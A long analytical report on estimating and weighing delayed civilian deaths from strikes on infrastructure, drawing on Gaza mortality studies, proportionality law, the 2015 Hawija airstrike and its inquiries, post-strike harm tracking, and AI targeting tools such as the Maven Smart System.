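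Abukmail and colleagues compared this result with their own projections. If non-violent excess deaths had occurred at a constant rate, the survey implied about 5,700 by 6 August 2024, with a range from 3,000 to 8,300. The projections for chronic illness, infection, and maternal and newborn deaths came to 10,056, or about 1.8 times as many. The researchers had expected their chronic illness model to underestimate deaths because it left out several diseases. It may still have done so, because the survey did not separate disease deaths by cause and the infection projections could account for the whole error.

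The score also depends on the version of the infection model. The comparison includes 5,782 deaths from infection. Replacing those with the 8,500 epidemic deaths, and counting no other infections, would bring the total to about 12,800, more than twice the survey's figure.

The overall projection for the six months also seems to have been too high. If the survey's violent and non-violent excess deaths are spread evenly over the fifteen months it covered, they come to about 33,000 in six months, compared with the 58,260 projected. The true number for those months was probably lower, since Gaza's health ministry had already recorded about 29,000 violent deaths by the time the projections came out. Paul Spiegel, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that they were "projections, not predictions", meaning that they showed what would happen if a scenario's assumptions held. That distinction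 is fair, but a commander deciding about a strike will use a projection as a prediction, so its accuracy still matters.

The ratio was far less accurate. The letter implied 149,000 indirect deaths, about 17 times the survey's estimate for the period up to January 2025. Khatib and colleagues set no end date, so some of those deaths could still occur. Spagat and colleagues think the ratio of non-violent to violent deaths has probably risen since their survey, because the ceasefire of January 2025 collapsed in March and Gaza City was in famine by August. But for the letter to be right, another 140,000 people would have to die of indirect causes.

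The survey also has weaknesses. The figure of 8,540 is based on only 64 non-violent deaths in the sample. Its confidence interval does not account for error in the peacetime baseline. If peacetime deaths were 10 per cent higher than assumed, the excess would fall by about 9 per cent. Interviewers could not reach northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where medical care was probably worst, and they could not interview households in which everyone had died. The researchers treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

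In June 2026 Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, published a letter challenging the sampling. The Jerusalem Post reports that they found one team, with 8 per cent of the sample, recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. According to Eyal (2026), in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, they also argue that interviewers kept mainly to homes along main roads and that relatives living apart may have reported the same death twice.

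Spagat and colleagues had already recalculated their estimate without that team's interviews, which lowered it to 64,100 violent deaths. They attributed the team's high count to the places it visited, which included heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. That answers the complaint about one team but not the one about main roads, which concerns the whole sample. Neither complaint is enough to defend the four-to-one ratio. Even with 64,100 violent deaths, the survey would have had to miss more than 240,000 indirect deaths for that ratio to hold.

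MSF (2025) surveyed 436 households of its own Palestinian staff, with 2,523 members, which provides a partial check on the larger survey. Abukmail and colleagues note that the share of deaths from causes other than injury was similar in the two. The families of medical workers are not typical of Gaza, and may get treatment more easily than others. But two separate surveys found that violence killed far more people there than disease did up to early 2025.

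### How large an error to expect

The Gaza projections used detailed health records, a recent census and advice from specialists in each kind of disease. Their estimate of deaths from causes other than injury was still about 1.8 times the survey's, and given the survey's uncertainty, it could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 times the true number. One test in one war can't establish a general margin of error. As a working rule, though, staff with good local data should expect their estimate to be too high or too low by a factor of two or three, and by more if they don't know how many people died in a normal month or whether cholera is already present.

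With a factor of three either way, the substation estimate of 10 deaths in the two-week scenario becomes a range of about 3 to 30. The estimate of 120 becomes 40 to 360, and the estimate of 600 becomes 200 to 1,800. These ranges don't cover mistakes in the probabilities, which are matters of judgement and may be the weakest inputs.

An estimate of "102 deaths" alone would hide the epidemic. A more useful entry in the target file might read:

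> Loss of the pumps would probably cause about 10 deaths in the following month. There is about a 30 per cent chance of a longer outage causing about 120 deaths, and about a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic causing about 600 deaths over six months. The average, weighted by probability, is about 100 deaths, plus 2 at the site. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of three. We assume 200 deaths in a normal month and have not confirmed whether the utility holds a spare transformer.

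The commander can use the last sentence to decide what to ask for next. If the utility has a spare and engineers could install it within three months, the staff could drop the no-repair scenario. The other two probabilities would rise to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the expected total would fall from 102 to about 47. If there is no spare, and clinics are already treating cholera, the staff should raise the estimate before anyone approves the strike.

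## Weighing later deaths and changing the plan of attack

The commander now has to decide whether about 100 later deaths would be excessive in relation to the advantage of disabling a military headquarters, but no common unit measures both. Gillard calls them incommensurable but says they can still be compared, since commanders do this constantly and human rights law requires similar judgements, such as weighing a person's rights against national security.

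### What "excessive" means

Gillard takes two easy cases from military manuals. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, but bombing an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not.

Courts and prosecutors have said little about the cases in between. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor declined to bring charges over a NATO airstrike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers stolen by the Taliban, reasoning that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to destroying the fuel and disrupting the Taliban's regional command. Israel's High Court had earlier considered a hypothetical sniper firing from his porch. It said soldiers could shoot back even if they hit a neighbour, but bombing the building and harming scores of people would be disproportionate. The two opinions are compatible because the targets differ,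 but neither explains how many deaths a given target can justify.

Lawyers also disagree about how far civilian harm must outweigh the military gain to count as "excessive". Corn (2023), in *Geoff Corn on “The Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality”*, thinks it must do so by much more than a slight margin. Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance has to be significant. The drafting history gives Corn some support, because the ICRC's original draft used the word "proportionate" and some states refused to accept it. But the states didn't define "excessive". If a commander thought the headquarters important enough to justify about 80 civilian deaths, an attack expected to cause 104 might be lawful on Corn's reading and unlawful on Gillard's.

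The usual test of proportionality is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded with the information available at the time. *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, a 2018 article by Henderson and Kate Reece, points out that this is a standard for judging decisions. The duty itself falls on whoever plans, decides on or carries out the attack. Some critics would accept the test only if the imagined commander had a more civilian outlook.

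The assessment of later deaths depends largely on what a reasonable commander would find out before attacking. According to the ICRC report, experts at a 2016 meeting agreed that a commander must consult specialists who are reasonably available, but disagreed about whether armed forces must have such specialists. One suggestion was that commanders could be legally required to consult an epidemiologist where waterborne disease is widespread and health services are weak. If the city already has cholera, a commander who never asked a doctor about the pumps would struggle to meet the standard, even if the final judgement was sincere.

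### Ten, 102 or 600 deaths

The estimate for the substation gives three figures a commander might use: 10 later deaths in the most likely scenario, 102 on average and 600 in the worst scenario. Suppose the commander has decided how many civilian deaths the headquarters could justify. The law sets no such limit, but assuming one shows how much the choice of figure matters.

| Figure used | Deaths, with the 2 at the site | If the limit is 50 | If the limit is 200 |
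|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 12 | Attack | Attack |
| Average | 104 | Do not attack | Attack |
| Worst scenario | 602 | Do not attack | Do not attack |

The legal case for using the most likely figure depends on the word "expected", which in ordinary speech often means what will probably happen. Henderson counts reverberating harm only if it is an expected consequence of the attack, and leaves out a "mere possibility". But a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic is more than a mere possibility, and a force that always used the most likely figure would be badly wrong over time. If it carried out ten such strikes in separate cities, it would predict a total of 100 later deaths, while the average total would be 1,020. The chance of at least one epidemic would be about 65 per cent.

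Using the average avoids that error, and it fits Gillard's view that a less likely harm should carry less weight but still count. In 2010, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal likewise argued that military advantage and civilian harm should both be weighted by their likelihood. Using the average is also morally attractive because it counts every resident's risk of death equally, whichever scenario it comes from.

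The average has two weaknesses. It depends on a probability of epidemic that the staff may have little basis for, and it treats a certain loss of 102 people as equal to a 17 per cent chance of losing 600. Many people would think the 17 per cent chance more serious. They may partly be thinking of the further deaths that follow when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals, but those deaths belong in the estimate of 600. Anyone who still gives the epidemic extra weight does so out of an aversion to disasters as such. That view is morally defensible, but the treaty doesn't require it.

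The law doesn't require a commander to assume the worst either, according to Kolb's article for the Lieber Institute. If it did, few attacks in a city would be possible, since almost any could lead to a catastrophe through some chain of accidents. Kolb adds that morality, public expectations and national rules of engagement often set a stricter standard. In his view, commanders in Western armies cannot accept even a somewhat remote risk of massive civilian harm, except perhaps for a military advantage of the highest importance.

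Adil Haque, replying to Gillard in Just Security, argues that a commander must hold back in any borderline case. He cites the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, under which "the interests of the civilian population should prevail" where there is reason for hesitation. He adds that attackers who seriously doubt whether the people near a target are civilians must presume that they are, and must not attack if killing that many civilians would be excessive. It would therefore be odd, he argues, to let them attack when they know the people are civilians and doubt only whether the deaths would be excessive.

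That argument is strong morally but weaker as a reading of the treaty. Additional Protocol I expressly creates a presumption that people are civilians but contains no matching presumption that harm is excessive. According to the same ICRC commentary, commanders have "a fairly broad margin of judgment".

Kolb's rule is narrower than it may sound, because a commander who need not assume an epidemic still can't assume there won't be one. The staff have put the chance of an epidemic at 10 per cent, and that risk is part of the harm they expect. They must also do everything feasible to check the facts before relying on doubt. A commander who approves the strike without asking whether the utility has a spare transformer is uncertain partly by choice. The average is therefore the best single figure to start from, provided the commander also sees the 600 and knows how uncertain its probability is.

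### Whether a later death counts for less

Some of the 600 people would die almost six months after the strike. A planner might give their deaths less weight for four reasons that are easy to confuse.

**Lower probability.** Gillard accepts that a long delay or a long chain of causes can make harm less likely and so reduce its weight. Delay matters here only because it can make the harm less certain. In the substation estimate, the staff have already multiplied the 600 deaths by 0.1, so reducing the figure again because the deaths are months away would count the same uncertainty twice.

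Delay gives engineers time to repair the substation and prevent the deaths. A few experts at the ICRC meeting would let an attacker take repairs into account if it reasonably and honestly expects them, for instance because the enemy has always repaired such damage quickly. Most thought that expected repairs could not make an otherwise disproportionate attack lawful. An attacker that promises to repair the damage could later change its mind without making the earlier attack unlawful. If prompt repairs allowed the attacker to do more damage next time, the defender would also have a reason to repair less.

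This dispute could change the substation estimate more than any medical question, because the average of 102 deaths includes a 60 per cent chance of repair within two weeks. If the staff ignored repairs, they would have to plan for an outcome closer to the third scenario, although an unrepaired substation need not lead to an epidemic. If they followed Gillard in giving early repair little weight, and treated the three scenarios as equally likely, the average would be about 243. The majority view is hard to apply strictly, since anyone who estimates deaths from an outage has to assume how long it lasts. The staff could report the figures with and without early repair, so that the commander can see how much it changes the estimate.

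**Causes shared with others.** Some experts at the meeting suggested asking whether the attack was the only, or at least the main, cause of the harm. Dividing responsibility makes sense when a court assigns blame afterwards, but it misleads an attacker deciding whether to strike. In the earlier example of an outage and an embargo that together kill 100 people, the strike adds 90 deaths to those the embargo would cause alone. An attacker that accepted half the responsibility would count only 50 deaths, leaving out 40 of those its strike would add.

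**Delay itself.** The last reason for discounting later deaths is that they happen later. It would apply even if those deaths were certain, unpreventable and due to the strike alone. Philosophers and economists have long debated whether delay alone can justify a discount. The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that valuing later enjoyments less because they are later is ethically indefensible. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The cut hurts just as much as it would have the next day. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, starts from a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone. That presumption doesn't depend on when the harm occurs, so anyone who wants to discount later deaths has to supply a reason.

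Economists' reasons for discounting don't fit later deaths well. One reason is that money invested today grows, so a smaller sum now can cover a larger expense later, but money can't compensate someone who has died. Another is that most people prefer their own pleasures sooner, which doesn't entitle them to give less weight to other people's later deaths. A third is that counting the distant future in full might demand unlimited sacrifices from people alive now, but the substation estimate covers only six months.

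A better argument is that someone who dies in the sixth month has had six more months of life. For a child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, that reduces the loss by less than 1 per cent. It would matter more for a frail patient with a year to live, but only if commanders weighed deaths by the years lost, and the treaty refers simply to "loss of civilian life". Provost and Wijenayake, in *Collateral kids*, argue for giving harm to a child a higher value than harm to an adult. If they are right, deaths from dirty water might count for more on average than deaths at the site, because diarrhoea is especially dangerous to young children.

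A discount for delay would have to be extreme to make later deaths count for little. At 5 per cent a year, a common rate for public projects, 600 deaths at the end of the sixth month would count as about 586. To reduce them to 60, a planner would have to cut the value of a life by about 32 per cent for every month of delay. Few people would defend that openly, but someone could build it into software through a discount factor without noticing.

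### Holding military advantage to the same standard

Military advantage can also be delayed and uncertain, since the headquarters might find a generator or move its work elsewhere. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) notes that scholars have examined civilian harm much more thoroughly than military advantage, and quotes Dinstein's warning that this advantage is not always easy to gauge.

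Gillard wants harm and advantage counted over the same period and weighed in the same way. A military advantage that takes a long time to arrive still counts, but the delay may make it less likely and so reduce its weight. Gillard's example of a delayed advantage comes from the 2006 talks on explosive remnants of war. Unexploded munitions might keep enemy troops out of an area for months, while also endangering civilians there.

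*Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, by Sari, quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that some recent interpretations define military advantage "with increasing generosity" while leaving long-term harm out of the assessment. The treaty does not support that imbalance, since its wording limits what counts as military advantage more tightly than what counts as harm.

The staff should work out the military advantage for each scenario, as they did for the deaths. If engineers repair the substation in two weeks, about 10 people die later, but the headquarters also gets its power back in two weeks. The commander can't justify the strike by weighing the advantage of a six-month outage against the deaths from a two-week one.

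The standard of proof should be the same for military advantage and later civilian deaths. If the staff count a 10 per cent chance that losing the headquarters would make the enemy retreat, they must also count a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic. Officers may still have better evidence for the advantage, because they know more about their own plans than about disease in a foreign city, and they can give the advantage more weight for that reason.

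### Repeated strikes

Several strikes can each look acceptable but together ruin a city's water supply. In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a series of attacks, each in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, might together be unlawful because of their cumulative harm. Gillard reports little if any support for this. She finds it counter-intuitive that individually lawful attacks could become unlawful when added up, and would instead ask whether the attacker took proper precautions.

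In 2013 a trial chamber judged months of shelling of East Mostar, in Bosnia, as a whole and found that it had caused excessive harm, without assessing each attack. The appeals chamber ruled in 2017 that the trial chamber should have set out the expected military advantage clearly. The shelling was still unlawful because it was indiscriminate.

Existing law still covers much of the problem. Gillard reads an "attack as a whole" to include all the strikes whose military advantage depends on one another. Suppose a city's pumps and a headquarters share three power lines, and any one line can supply both. Cutting one or two lines achieves nothing, so a commander's plan to cut all three is a single attack, and the commander must count all the resulting deaths from the start.

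If the strikes are separate, recounting the working equipment after each one isn't enough, because each loss of spare capacity also raises the risk of a later failure. Gillard notes that further damage to a water system matters more when earlier attacks have already damaged it. Suppose two unrelated strikes, each aimed at something else, cut two of a city's three water lines. Neither stops the water, but after the second the city depends on one line. If that line has a 20 per cent chance of failing before repairs, and its failure would kill 100 people, the second strike adds an average of 20 deaths, which an assessor would miss by waiting until a third strike cut the last line.

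Even with this method, senior commanders still need to look at the whole campaign. A hundred strikes that each kill three people may be lawful individually, but commanders should ask whether different methods of attack could have prevented many of the 300 deaths. Current law addresses that question mainly through the rules on precautions.

### Changing the plan

Because precautions are a separate duty, the commander doesn't have to settle the hardest question of proportionality before trying to reduce the expected deaths. Corn argues, in a passage quoted in *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities*, that giving priority to precautions will often suit military thinking better than the "more amorphous" proportionality rule. Sari also thinks efforts to strengthen the law would do better to focus on precautions. They are probably right about delayed harm, because officers who can't agree whether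 104 deaths are excessive can still agree that 50 would be better.

The first precaution is to consider another target. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker with a choice between military objectives offering a similar advantage to attack the one expected to endanger civilians least. Suppose a direct strike on the headquarters would kill 15 civilians, while the standard estimate for the substation is 2 deaths. With later deaths included, striking the substation looks about seven times as dangerous as striking the headquarters. An estimate that leaves out lost services can therefore lead a conscientious commander to choose the more dangerous target.

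Waiting until a cholera outbreak has ended or the coldest weeks have passed may also reduce the later deaths considerably. But the headquarters may become more dangerous in the meantime, or it may move, in which case there may be no reason to strike the substation at all.

To preserve a system's civilian function, Morais Figueiredo recommends considering which part of it an attack would affect. According to the ICRC report, one belligerent consulted refinery engineers before attacking oil installations held by the Islamic State group, to avoid destroying the installations completely and make them easier to repair later.

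The best-known example of such a change is the targeting of Iraq's power system. Kolb cites figures showing that the 1991 bombing reduced the country's generating capacity to 15 per cent of its pre-war level. In 2003, according to the ICRC report, the American-led coalition targeted switching stations instead of power stations, because switching stations were easier to repair and the outages were less likely to last. The comparison doesn't show how many lives the change saved, because looting and the collapse of the government also damaged services after the invasion.

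One expert at the ICRC meeting thought the coalition might have acted out of policy rather than a sense of legal obligation. That possibility weakens the change as evidence of customary law, and governments can reverse a policy. But the law requires feasible precautions, and a force that took this one in 2003 would need a good reason to say it is not feasible today.

An attacker can also make repair more likely by giving engineers safe access to the site and letting spare parts through a blockade. Suppose this arrangement reduced the chance of no repair from 10 to 2 per cent and raised the chance of a two-week repair by the same amount. The average number of later deaths would fall from 102 to about 55. Under the majority view at the ICRC meeting, the commander couldn't use the lower figure to justify an attack that was otherwise disproportionate, but the arrangement would still be worth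 making because it would reduce expected deaths by about 47.

But repairing the substation would also restore power to the headquarters, which might lead to a second strike. Backup power for the pumps avoids this problem. An attacker can rarely install a generator in an enemy city, but it may be able to let an aid agency bring in generators, fuel and chlorine. Running even a quarter of the pumps would keep the water supply above the humanitarian minimum, provided the deliveries arrived.

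Morais Figueiredo also proposes that strikes above a certain level of expected harm require approval from a more senior commander or a political leader. She would make likely reverberating effects one reason to put an object on a restricted target list, and would review targets periodically after approval. A review would help if cholera had reached the city since the staff wrote their estimate. But the number of people who depend on the substation should itself trigger the referral, because a minister who sees only "2 deaths" knows no more than the local commander did.

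### Facilities that civilians cannot do without

In a 2002 article in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, Henry Shue and David Wippman proposed a more general limit on attacks against dual-use facilities that perform indispensable civilian functions. Restricting attacks on such facilities as a class would make the city's protection depend less on case-by-case estimates, such as whether an analyst put the chance of an epidemic at 5 or 20 per cent. It would also make a series of small strikes harder to justify one at a time.

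A complete ban would have serious drawbacks. Armed forces could connect more of their equipment to the civilian grid and gain protection from it, and attackers might turn to targets in crowded districts instead. In a scenario the ICRC put to its experts, a command post stood in a densely populated city centre, where attacking it directly would be disproportionate, and its power station stood on the outskirts. Protecting the power station completely might leave the attacker with no lawful way to disable the command post.

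A strong presumption against attack would be easier for armed forces to accept, and a government could adopt one in its own rules of engagement without a new treaty. Before an attack on the substation, the staff would have to show that disabling the headquarters was important enough to justify an exception and that they had no other feasible way to do it. The commander would need to decide whether 104 deaths were too many only after the staff had shown both.

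## Following up harm after the strike

Suppose the commander approves the strike on the substation. The target file contains forecasts of 10, 120 or 600 later deaths, and over the next six months somebody could find out which was closest. Armed forces check the results of their attacks, but usually within days, and mainly to decide whether to attack again.

### What staff check in the first days

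The usual check, battle damage assessment, has three levels. In the physical assessment, staff establish what the weapon broke, often from cockpit video or aerial images. In the functional assessment, they judge whether the target can still function and how long repairs would take. In the system assessment, they judge how the loss affects the larger enemy system the target belongs to. For the substation, they would look for burnt transformers, estimate how long the power will stay off, and judge how well the headquarters can work without that power.

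The functional assessment would give a water engineer much of what she needs, because the repair time is the same for the headquarters and the pumps. But the staff are interested in the enemy's command network, so they have no reason to trace the other cable to the waterworks.

A collateral damage assessment looks for unintended harm, often in the same images. These can show a collapsed house but not the loss of running water. In September 2024 the US military issued a notice that added civilian harm to its assessment procedure, though the Pentagon is now reviewing its whole civilian harm policy. American casualty reports have usually left out damage to infrastructure if the strike itself killed or injured nobody, so a night attack on the substation, with the control room empty, might not appear in them.

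The delay between a strike and the harm it causes makes the gap worse. In White Nile State, cholera broke out four days after the attack on the power plant. In the substation example, a three-month outage raises deaths for four months. Staff who finish their assessment in the first week would at best see the start of an outbreak.

### The strike on Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State group (ISIS) made car bombs. The Netherlands belonged to an American-led coalition whose limit for expected civilian casualties was zero. A Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), reconstructed the planning. The first plan exceeded the limit, so the planners changed the weapons. The new estimate, rated "5 Low", was one civilian casualty by day, the site's guard, and none at night.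 Dutch officers then had the attack moved from 9 p.m. to around midnight because people in Hawija went outside in the evening to cool off.

The bombs set off explosives stored in the factory. US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) lists 111 destroyed buildings around the target and another 25 in a residential area about 150 metres to the north. A further 544 buildings were less severely damaged. At least 70 civilians died.

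The estimate had left out secondary explosions, as the standard method does. The American investigator found the attack lawful and thought nobody could have expected so large an explosion, since thirteen other recent strikes on similar sites had caused nothing like it. Thirteen strikes are weak evidence, because even if one such site in ten held enough explosives to devastate a district, there would be about a one in four chance of hitting thirteen without a disaster. American officers gave the commission better evidence when they said that attacks on bomb factories over several decades had produced nothing similar, but the Dutch had never systematically analysed their own earlier strikes.

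The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) summarises its main findings in an addendum. The intelligence services failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. Both the Dutch and the American forces should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone, and that displaced families were sheltering there. The American commander knowingly took a risk by attacking near housing with limited intelligence. The Dutch government also took a risk by posting neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser to the coalition's air operations centre.

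### What the city lost

The explosion also damaged services that people in Hawija depended on. Kanetake (2022), in *The Hawija airstrike*, summarises *After the Strike*, a study by Azeem and colleagues based on interviews and visits in 2021. The explosion destroyed the city's electricity substation and damaged water pipes, the hospital, a health centre and six schools. The loss of power disrupted the water supply. Farmers had less water for irrigation, so harvests shrank and mechanics who repaired farm machinery lost their work. Families who had lost an earner or a shop went into debt, and more children went out to work. One man who lost seven relatives believed that two or three of them would have survived with proper medical supplies.

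Six years later the industrial district was still in ruins. The mayor told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, that owners had rebuilt fewer than 40 per cent of the buildings and that the area was still short of water and electricity.

This is good evidence that the losses lasted, but it cannot show what share of them the strike caused. Under ISIS, electricity was already limited by January 2015 and many doctors had fled. The interviewees were also recalling events from six years earlier. *After the Strike* reports 6,000 damaged homes, far more than the 680 buildings in the American count. Broken windows and cracked walls, which are hard to see from above, may explain part of the difference. Kanetake does not estimate how many people later died from lack of water or medical care. Making an estimate now would be very difficult without records of the water supply and the death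 rate from before the strike.

### What the first checks recorded

Officials had information about the harm within days. A few hours after the strike, the Dutch detachment commander telephoned the ministry to warn of possible civilian casualties. A Dutch jet filmed the area that morning. On 5 June American staff reported "confirmed collateral damage", and by 17 June a US military database included the figure of 70 dead. US Army Central finished its investigation on 20 August. The released text, which is partly redacted, grades buildings by blast damage but does not mention water or electricity, so a substation serving a whole city would count as one destroyed building.

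The Dutch after-action forms had a different weakness, because officers recorded only what they or a coalition partner had observed as fact. According to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter from the defence minister to parliament, only one of more than 500 forms from 2014 to 2016 mentioned suspected civilian casualties. The commission thought the detachment commander should have included his suspicion. A separate inquiry cleared him in December 2025 because he had followed normal practice and had been open with the ministry. Recording only observed facts would exclude nearly all delayed harm, since pilots cannot observe later illnesses such as typhoid.

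The two inquiries also interpreted the film from the next morning differently. The one that cleared the commander noted that normal life had resumed. The commission, in a letter to the minister, wrote that the explosion had wiped out an industrial zone and seriously damaged the nearest housing. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can be out in the streets even if their city will be short of water for years.

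The ministry had told the commission that this film no longer existed, then found it at an air base in March 2025. A third inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld it, and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and the ministry's handling of its archives. A six-month follow-up would face the same problems if it depended on the files of a unit that goes home after a few months.

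### Repairs and reforms

The Dutch public learned in October 2019 that its air force had carried out the strike. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the government denied liability. The government paid no individual compensation but spent €4.5 million on clearing rubble, repairing the electricity network and water system, and rebuilding shops. Two aid organisations finished the work in October 2022 and February 2023, more than seven years after the strike. Just Security reports criticism that the projects did too little to involve local people and had little to do with the harm. The minister accepted the commission's verdict that the help was "too little and too late".

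In January 2026 he apologised in Hawija and promised new projects. The ministry had said in June 2024 that it would look into medical help for children hurt in the strike, but *Ten years after Hawija*, a timeline by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, records no later news of progress.

The Ministerie van Defensie now also has a public procedure and a contact point for reports of civilian casualties, and it must tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal investigation. Before, during and after each mission, it reviews how much it can publish. It also plans better intelligence, better-prepared experts and a database of weapon use. For a later inquiry into another strike in Iraq, the ministry had investigators interview Iraqi civilians and visit the site. The investigators concluded that the strike had probably killed seven people.

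These are real improvements, but the new reporting procedure starts when somebody suspects civilian casualties, which might not happen until weeks after an attack on the substation.

### What to record, and from whom

The 88 states that had endorsed the 2022 Political Declaration on explosive weapons by October 2025 made non-binding commitments to collect, share and publish data on both the direct and indirect effects of their operations. They also agreed to assess battle damage, identify lessons, and help the UN, the ICRC and civil society groups gather their own data. A government that made these commitments can hardly object in principle to checking whether civilians still have running water after a strike.

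*Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a November 2025 UNIDIR report by Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, describes how forces could meet these commitments. It recommends civilian-harm tracking, an internal process through which a force gathers data on the deaths, injuries and damage its own operations cause. Many armed forces still don't do this systematically.

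The record should begin before the attack, with the condition of local services and what each depends on. Afterwards, staff add the time, place, target and type of weapon, which also helps the teams that clear unexploded munitions. They then record damage, interruptions to services and harm to people, broken down by age, sex and disability. If a decision-support system recommended the target, the record should include that too. Much of the information has to come from utilities, hospitals and aid agencies, so Morais Figueiredo and Lewis propose standard formats for locations and functions. Without them, the same pumping station could have different names in the utility's and the military's lists.

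They distinguish between learning during an operation and making longer-term changes to training and doctrine. If staff find on the third day that the city's pumps had no generator, they can check for one before the next strike. The force should change its standard procedure if the same surprise turns up after ten strikes.

### A schedule for the substation

Four checks would cover the scenarios in the target file:

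| Day | What to measure | Who is likely to know | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hours of pumping, litres of water per person, chlorine at the tap, hospital power | Water utility, hospitals, aid agencies | The week before the strike; districts with a separate power supply |
| 30 | Weekly cases of diarrhoea, cholera tests, progress of repairs | Clinics, public health staff, electricity utility | The same weeks in earlier years; nearby cities that kept their power |
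| 90 | Deaths from all causes by age and sex, malnourished children | Death register, clinics, household survey | The normal 600 deaths; the change in the nearby cities |
| 180 | Total deaths, people who have left, services still missing | The same sources, camps for displaced people | The normal 1,200 deaths; the nearby cities; the original forecast |

Day 3 is just before rationed water in the city's tanks would run out, so there is still time to let in fuel or a repair crew. Day 90 matches the three-month repair scenario, and day 180 matches the end of the six-month epidemic. Clinics should report every week between these dates, because an outbreak as fast as the one in White Nile would be past its peak by day 30.

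Using a comparison group can change the estimate of excess deaths considerably. Suppose the register shows 690 deaths in the substation city in the first 90 days, 90 more than normal. Over the same period, a heatwave has raised deaths in nearby cities by 5 per cent, from 3,000 to 3,150. The substation city would therefore probably have had about 630 deaths without the strike, which makes the excess about 60 rather than 90.

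Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere between about 4 and 116. With only a town of 200,000 people for comparison, the range would run from below zero to nearly 150, and the staff could not tell whether the strike had killed anyone. They should choose a large comparison area and check that it hasn't taken in many of the city's displaced people.

Anyone tracking deaths after a strike also has to count who has left. If 50,000 typical residents had gone, the normal number of deaths would fall from 200 a month to 175. If the register still showed 200, the death toll would appear normal, although 25 of those deaths would be excess.

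### Cost, access, security and attribution

No force could follow up every strike for six months. Dutch jets, for example, used weapons more than 2,100 times over Iraq and Syria. A force could limit the full schedule to attacks that damage something that more than, say, 10,000 people depend on, and close the file early if services and illness are back to normal by day 30. Most of the work would be telephone calls and record-keeping. Not following up can also be expensive. The Dutch paid for repairs and then for a commission that worked for four years.

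Access is harder, since the attacker often doesn't control the ground. ISIS held Hawija until October 2017. But in April 2015, two months before the strike, the ICRC had told Dutch diplomats that its local network could help find out what air attacks had done. Officials met the ICRC in September, and the commission could not establish what came of it. Where nobody can visit, staff can still check satellite images of light at night and call utility workers, though both methods show the state of services better than the number of deaths.

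An independent body could reduce the danger to aid workers who share information by holding the detailed records itself and giving the armed forces only totals, such as litres of water per person in each district. It could also delay publishing details of the city's most important pumps. The defending government may exaggerate, as Iraq's did in the 1999 survey of child deaths, so the independent body should compare official figures with clinic records and satellite images.

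Attribution will often remain uncertain, because an embargo, a heatwave or another side's attack may have contributed to the same deaths. Staff should state that uncertainty in the record, but they should still make an entry. For Hawija, American staff applied a "more likely than not" standard and recorded 70 deaths that they could not confirm individually. For the substation, the entry at day 90 could include the estimate of about 60 excess deaths, the range from 4 to 116, the comparison cities and the other likely causes. The planners of the next strike could check their forecast against this record, and anyone training an AI system to predict such harm would need it too.

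## Judging the AI targeting tools now in use

Armed forces now use AI to find targets, rank them and suggest ways of attacking them. The same software could in principle warn a commander that a targeted substation also powers the city's pumps, but there is little public evidence that any of the best-known tools would do so. Much about these tools is secret, and public accounts mix official statements, press reports and guesswork.

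### Maven and its language models

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

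*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a detailed public description of Maven based on official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target. The user can then compare available units by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result. According to CSIS, the display also shows where civilian populations are.

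Two Palantir functions could prevent a bomb from hitting a civilian building such as a clinic. The company's brochure, *Target Workbench*, advertises a link between its target queue and the no-strike list. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that another function requires operators to search a set of data sources for schools, hospitals or housing near a target.

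Neither the search nor the no-strike list would necessarily reveal the problem with the substation. A search of the surrounding streets would miss the pumps, which are elsewhere in the city, and the substation is on the no-strike list only if a commander has added it. This is an inference from public descriptions. Users choose the data sources for the search, so a careful team could include a map of the water network, but CSIS does not list any forecast of power cuts, illness or later deaths among Maven's functions.

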